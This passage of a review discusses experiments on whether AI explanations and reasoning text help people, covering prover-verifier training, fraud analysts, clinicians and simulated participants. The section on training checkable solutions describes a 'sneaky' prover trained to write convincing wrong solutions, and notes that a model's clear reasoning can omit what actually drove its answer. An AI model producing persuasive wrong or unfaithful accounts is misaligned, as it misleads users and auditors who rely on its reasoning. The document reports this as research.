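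Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions, choosing the one influential sentence from four. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On half of the questions, most participants chose the same sentence, but it was right only about 40% of the time. Spending longer on a question did not improve accuracy.

This is strong evidence that readers are poor at this particular task, but it does not show that they misunderstand the reasoning in every useful sense. In one example from the paper, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, because the model began its next sentence differently when that remark was deleted. An earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint is an obvious choice, but deleting it changed nothing, perhaps because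 the model could still read the length in the original problem. A reader could choose the wrong sentence and still follow the calculation, predict the final answer or catch a mistake in it.

The results also varied by model, with 38% correct for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3. There were only about 25 questions per model, so the difference could partly reflect which questions the researchers happened to select. Designers should not treat reasoning text as a record of what caused each step. They would need another experiment to decide whether it helps users check answers.

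Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared two ways of presenting solutions to maths problems. One group of participants saw ordinary step-by-step solutions. The other saw solutions divided into self-contained steps, with links showing which earlier steps each one used. Each participant checked four solutions by the same language model, two of which were wrong.

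| | Ordinary reasoning (43 people) | Structured reasoning (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| People who spotted at least one mistake | 24 | 13 |

People found the structured version significantly easier to use and more useful, but they did not judge solutions more accurately with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 17 percentage points worse to 5 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely. More worryingly, only 35% of the structured group ever spotted a mistake, compared with 56% of the other group (last row). That difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.06), and Schröppel had not planned to test it.

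The structured solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled any benefit of the layout. Schröppel also excluded 42 of the 122 recruits for failing attention checks or repeatedly copying text, which may have made the groups less comparable.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also try to make reasoning easier to read during training, which requires an automatic measure of legibility. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), for example, cuts reasoning off before the answer and has other language models predict where it is heading. But text that another language model can follow may not be clear to people.

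Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models for legibility and then tested the results on people. They had found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school maths problems could make its solutions harder to check. Their method therefore adds a smaller model, the verifier, and repeats three steps:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
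2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The verifier's judgement works like a regulariser, since among equally correct solutions it favours those that a weaker reader can check. The sneaky prover makes this pressure harder to exploit by continually producing new convincing errors that the verifier has to learn to reject. Without those errors, the helpful prover might learn to get its solutions accepted with superficial features that wrong solutions could share.

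The researchers then had people judge solutions from different stages of training in limited time. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on. Most of the penalties discussed earlier lack this kind of evidence that the benefit to people grew as optimisation continued.

People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The same process can therefore make wrong solutions harder to catch, so a user who does not know what a model was rewarded for cannot take a clear solution as a sign that it is correct. The method also relied on maths problems with known answers to label the verifier's training data, and many questions about law or medicine have no answer key.

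A checkable solution may also be an unfaithful explanation, because a model can write a clear solution that omits what influenced its answer. Someone who needs a correct answer to a maths problem can still use such a solution, but an auditor who wants to know whether a lending model used an applicant's race needs evidence about the model's computation, which training for checkable solutions does not provide.

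## How far a result generalises

Even a sound, successful experiment may not show whether a bank's loan officers would also benefit when working with the bank's own files and model, because the experiment tested other people on another task.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

Designers use experiments on explanations to support at least four different claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
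|---|---|
| The explanation caused this difference, among these people, on this task | Random assignment, a control group with the same advice but no explanation, and enough data to rule out luck |
| The same holds for other people | Participants from the group that will use the explanation, or repeats with several groups |
| It holds for other tasks and models | Repeats with several tasks and several models |
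| The property is safe to optimise | Tests on people using models trained to have more and more of the property |

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match their claims to the type of evaluation they ran. In practice, people often try to support a claim about other tasks by recruiting more participants, which doesn't work. As an estimate of a format's average benefit across tasks, an experiment has a standard error of about

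√(s² + τ²/k)

where s is the error from testing a limited number of people, τ is the standard deviation of the true benefit between tasks, and k is the number of tasks. Suppose 1,000 participants reduce s to 1 percentage point, but the true benefit varies between tasks by 5 points. With a single task, the standard error is √(1 + 25), or 5.1 points. If the researchers spread the same 1,000 people over five tasks, it falls to about 2.4.

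The tasks also have to differ in relevant ways for similar results to be good evidence that a finding generalises. Lage and colleagues found similar results for alien recipes and medicines, but this is weak evidence about other tasks because the rules had the same logic. Their search for easy decision trees favoured different kinds of simplicity on its two datasets.

Evidence that a property is safe to optimise is the scarcest kind. Kirchner and colleagues came closest to providing it by testing solutions from successive stages of training.

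### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a way to find out which results apply to other tasks. They imagine a matrix with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and entries that record how well people do the task with the method. One entry might show how much a decision tree with fewer than four levels helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. If two tasks have similar entries across many methods, they probably have something in common, and a designer could use results from one to choose a method for the other.

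Websites recommend films in much the same way. An algorithm tries to approximate each entry as

entry for task i and method j ≈ Σₖ aᵢₖ bⱼₖ

where aᵢₖ is how much the task needs some quality k and bⱼₖ is how much of it the method provides. Suppose a bedside decision needs quick reading (0.9) far more than detail (0.1), and a short rule scores 0.8 for quickness and 0.2 for detail. The predicted entry is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, even if nobody has tested that rule at a bedside.

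The algorithm doesn't identify the qualities its numbers represent, so Doshi-Velez and Kim offer guesses. They suggest that tasks differ in whether users need to understand one output or the whole model, in how much time and expertise users have, and in what the designers failed to specify. Preventing medical errors at the bedside might therefore resemble moderating social media posts, since both involve quick decisions about single cases. They suggest that methods differ in the kind and number of cognitive chunks (the basic units of an explanation), in how the chunks combine, and in how the method expresses uncertainty. Cheaper laboratory experiments could test these guesses one at a time.

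Filling the matrix would be expensive, because each entry requires an experiment in a real application. With 20 tasks, 10 methods and two hidden qualities, the algorithm has 2 × (20 + 10 − 2) = 56 independent numbers to estimate, so it needs at least 56 entries. In 2022, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues called such experiments rare in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* and discussed two earlier ones, both with serious design problems. A few more have followed, but most of the matrix is still empty. The existing results also use different measures, such as accuracy or lost revenue, and different baselines. Haag's meta-analysis puts results on one scale, but it averages over the differences between tasks that the matrix is meant to show. Moshkovitz and colleagues doubt that one benchmark could suit every task, and a filled matrix would show which tasks could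 share one.

### Fraud analysts at work

Amarasinghe and colleagues' own experiment fills part of one row. An online retailer's model scored each transaction for fraud risk. The retailer's system automatically approved or declined the clear cases and sent uncertain ones to human analysts, who could approve, decline or escalate them. Three professional analysts reviewed 500 past transactions in each of seven conditions. Three conditions added feature attributions from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) or TreeInterpreter, a similar tool. Two others were placebos, which listed random features or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

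| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Transaction and model's score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
| Both, with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| Both, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| Both, with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| Both, with random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| Both, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

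Revenue lost is the cost of wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The score made analysts much faster. Explanations did not significantly change the revenue lost, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. Analysts still felt more confident with explanations: they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

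An earlier experiment with the same three analysts and the same three tools reached a different conclusion. Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, found that explanations recovered much of the accuracy that analysts had lost when they saw the model's score. But half of the transactions in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in reality, and the researchers judged analysts by accuracy. At the real rate, somebody who approved every transaction would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

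Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' calculation, approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, while blocking a genuine one costs $80. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table and the largest loss of revenue, although the differences could be due to chance. The later experiment changed several other things, including the option to escalate, so we can't tell which change reversed the conclusion. But if a result doesn't hold when the same people do a more realistic version of the same job, it is a poor guide to a different job.

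The later experiment has weaknesses too. With only three analysts, the researchers randomised transactions instead of people, so the results may not hold even for other fraud analysts. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order and may have learned to ignore explanations by the end. The experiment could also have missed a useful benefit, since margins in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) imply that TreeSHAP might have reduced the loss by as much as 2.4 percentage points, about a quarter of the total.

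### Lay people matching documents, and clinicians

Conference organisers assigning reviewers to scientific papers often see a score for how well each reviewer's past work matches the paper. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what else would help. They tested 271 people recruited online, rather than organisers, on the simplified task of matching a summary to one of three news articles within three minutes. Each article had a score from a model, and some groups also saw highlighted passages.

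The article with the highest score was the right one for only a third of the hard questions. People who saw only the scores were right 46.6% of the time. Highlights from SHAP, which showed what had influenced the score, reduced accuracy to 35.2%, and highlights from a summarising program reduced it to 36.7%. A method designed for the task, which highlighted sentences similar to those in the summary, raised accuracy to 58.6% and made people faster. All these differences in accuracy were statistically significant, but most people in every group said the highlights had helped.

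The successful highlights marked what people needed to compare and did not explain the model, whereas SHAP marked the reasons for a score that was usually misleading. The result is good evidence for designing help around a task, but weak evidence about conference organisers, who know their field and read long publication records. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, described the experiment as using proxy users and a proxy task, and planned to move to more realistic settings.

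Professionals and lay people both failed to benefit from feature attributions, though both felt better with them. That agreement makes it harder to blame the failures on inexperienced participants. But the two experiments differed in task, model and measure, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of expertise. A direct test would give both groups the same cases. Expertise could reduce the benefit of attributions if analysts already look at what the explanation highlights, or increase it if only an expert can tell that a highlighted reason is wrong.

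Experiments with clinicians have been more encouraging. Bhattacharya and colleagues had 70 healthcare professionals improve a model by correcting its training data. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports that each participant used a dashboard that described the data and its faults, one that showed feature importance and rules, or one that combined the two. The combined dashboard led to significantly more accurate models than either of the others. This supports choosing the combined dashboard for that task, but there was apparently no group without explanations, so the benefit of having any explanation is unknown.

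Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise another clinical experiment for a similar reason. Five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than on their own. They never saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may have produced the whole improvement.

### Algorithms trained on what participants would see

Since professionals are scarce, researchers have looked for substitutes that could at least narrow the options. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* trains an ordinary machine-learning model, called an agent, on the information a participant would receive. The agent learns the correct answers from examples, and researchers then test it on new cases. If it does better with one explanation than with another, the first explanation contains more information relevant to the task.

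The paper compares agents with people on three tasks. The first was Hase and Bansal's forward simulation. In the second, participants said whether increasing a feature would raise the model's output. In the third, they judged whether the training data had an average in place of missing ages. The second and third tasks had 20 people per explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
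|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | Additive model | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Fault in the data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | Additive model | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None | 67% | 41% |

Large differences between explanations in the agents' results also appeared in people's. The agents' results correctly identified LIME as helpful for judging a change, and SHAP and the additive model (which adds up a separate curve for each feature) as helpful for finding the fault. Small differences did not generalise in this way, as the agents judged changes slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. The agents were also far more accurate than people throughout, so their accuracy cannot be used to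 predict people's.

Martin and colleagues tried the method on the fraud experiment. The agents did about equally well with each explanation and with none, which matches the analysts' results. However, two noisy experiments can easily both show no difference. On a more demanding test, predicting individual analysts' decisions, the agents did no better than the fraud model's own score, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.73 against 0.70 to 0.73. This is unsurprising, because the agents learned to detect fraud, not to imitate analysts.

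### A model of how people reason

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) set out to imitate how people reason when they predict a model's outputs. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while making such predictions from tables with five features. When bars showed each feature's contribution for or against an output, everyone roughly added up the bars. When bars showed only how important each feature was, people used several strategies. Some looked for earlier cases with similar values on the important features. Others treated the importance scores as if they were the values, which does not work well.

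The researchers wrote each strategy as a program with an imperfect memory. To compare a new case x with a remembered case x′, the program calculates

similarity = exp(−α d(x, x′)) × Δt^(−0.5)

where d is the distance between the cases, α is how sensitive the person is to distance, and Δt is the time since the person saw x′. It then predicts each output with a probability equal to that output's share of the total similarity. If two remembered cases are equally close to the new one, but one is four steps old and the other one step old, their weights are 0.5 and 1. The program therefore predicts the more recent case's output with probability 2/3.

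Next, the researchers collected predictions from 335 people online and found the strategy and settings that best matched each person. Simulated participants with these settings reproduced the human groups' average accuracy almost exactly (r = 0.988). This figure overstates the method's accuracy because the settings were chosen to match those same people.

The match to individuals was less convincing. CoAX assigned higher probabilities to people's answers than standard algorithms did, but it also has more adjustable settings. For people who saw contributions, it scored 25.7 on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra settings (lower is better), while two standard algorithms scored 21.3 and 22.3. Random guessing was the best match for 14% of participants. Two of the strategies also did worse on the wine data than on the other datasets.

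Bin Rawshan and colleagues then used the simulated participants for experiments nobody had run. One prediction was that extra features make a model harder to anticipate without explanations but easier with contribution bars, which they present as a hypothesis to test on people. They also suggest training explanation methods on CoAX's simulated decisions, but warn that CoAX covers only forward simulation and that optimising for it could neglect other goals. A designer who did this would need evidence that the simulated participants still behave like people when shown explanations designed to suit the simulation.

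### Language models as participants

Language models used in place of human subjects need no fitting and can read almost any explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven models repeat an experiment that compared counterfactual with causal explanations. The models reproduced most of its conclusions, but how closely they agreed with people depended on the model and on settings such as memory.

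Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on five experiments. They wanted the models to rank explanations as people do, even if the scores were wrong. If μ is people's average score with an explanation and ε is the language model's error, the ranking of explanations i and j is safe as long as

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

In one of the experiments, people learned to judge blood alcohol levels and then scored 63.6% after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. A language model simulating these people could score 20 points too high on both formats and still rank them correctly. But if it scored 20 points too high on counterfactual explanations and 23 too high on causal ones, it would reverse the ranking. Small differences between good formats are therefore the hardest to simulate, and designers often need to know them.

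In an experiment on film recommendations, GPT-5's ratings of six kinds of explanation had a correlation of 0.90 with people's. On the healthcare professionals' task, 12 of the 14 models ranked the three dashboards in an order that correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five had 95% intervals entirely above zero. Half of all possible rankings of three dashboards would correlate positively, so a positive correlation alone is weak evidence of agreement. The intervals also don't include uncertainty in the human ranking, although another 70 professionals might have ranked the dashboards differently.

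A language model may already have learned the answers to a published task. Kenny and colleagues suspected that the models had learned the blood alcohol formula, so they gave them invented data instead. As a result, the models and the people did slightly different tasks.

Evidence from outside explanation research is also mixed. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found that it could not simulate them accurately because it showed signs of bias and lacked depth. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of questions. The models then responded differently from people, even CENTAUR, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues recommend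 checking language models against people in every new application.

That advice limits the savings from using a language model. A designer can use the model to discard weak candidates or explore variations on an experiment that people have already done, but supporting a claim about nurses still requires testing nurses.

### The best decision an ideal user could make

When an experiment finds no benefit, a designer needs to know whether to replace the explanation, present it differently or give up on explaining that task. Guo and colleagues suggest working out first how well an ideal user could decide. This user knows all the relevant probabilities and always chooses the action with the best expected result. With no information about the individual case, the ideal user's score is

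R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

Here a is the action, such as approving a loan, s is the unknown fact, such as whether the applicant will repay, and u(a, s) is the value of the result. With information v about each case, the score becomes

R(v) = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v]]

The difference, R(v) − R₀, is the most that the information can be worth.

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal user who has the case file and the model's output gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them, because this user could have worked out everything in it. Such an explanation can therefore help people only in tasks where the file contains useful information that they are not already using.

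Suppose 60 of a bank's 100 applicants would repay and 40 would default, and the score is the share of correct decisions. With no other information, the best policy is to approve everyone, which scores 60%. Now suppose an explanation flags unverified income for 30 of the applicants who would default and 10 of those who would repay. An ideal user refuses the 40 flagged applicants and approves the other 60, making 30 correct refusals and 50 correct approvals, for a score of 80%.

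Three banks run an experiment with their officers. Two use this flag, and the third uses one that is equally common among repayers and defaulters.

| | Officers without the flag | Ideal user with officers' decisions and the flag | Officers with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative flag | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Informative flag, but officers already check income | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Informative flag that officers mostly ignore | 60% | 80% | 62% |

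All three experiments would probably report no significant difference, but the banks should respond differently. The bank with the uninformative flag should try another explanation. Where officers already check income, no explanation of that fact can help. The bank whose officers ignore the flag should keep its content and improve the display or the training, since officers gained only 2 of the 20 points available.

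The answer also depends on what mistakes cost. If a default cost five times what a repaid loan earned, approving the 60 unflagged applicants would make no money, because the 10 defaults would cancel the earnings from the 50 repaid loans. The flag would then raise accuracy by 20 points but be no more profitable than refusing everyone.

Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own decisions had missed, so it is unsurprising that they didn't help. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were poor judges on their own and had much more to gain. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples by 8. But random heatmaps raised it by 7, so much of the gain may have had little to do with what the heatmaps showed. *Towards Human-centered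 Explainable AI* warns that most experiments do not check beforehand whether explanations are faithful and may measure only a placebo effect.

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends that researchers first confirm that information about individual cases is worth having, then that people are not already using it, and only then run the experiment and compare the result with the ideal. The first two checks need only past cases with known outcomes and a sample of unaided human decisions, so they could save a hospital or a bank from running an experiment that had no chance of success.

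No real user knows all the probabilities, so the ideal score is an upper limit that users can't realistically be expected to reach. With images or text, researchers must also group similar cases to estimate this score, and a poor grouping can hide useful information. More fundamentally, the calculation requires a formula for a good decision, and people often need explanations because nobody has a complete formula. A loan officer who overrules a refusal because its reasons seem unfair could lower the score and still be right. Hullman agrees that a fuller account would have to cover wrongly specified decision problems.
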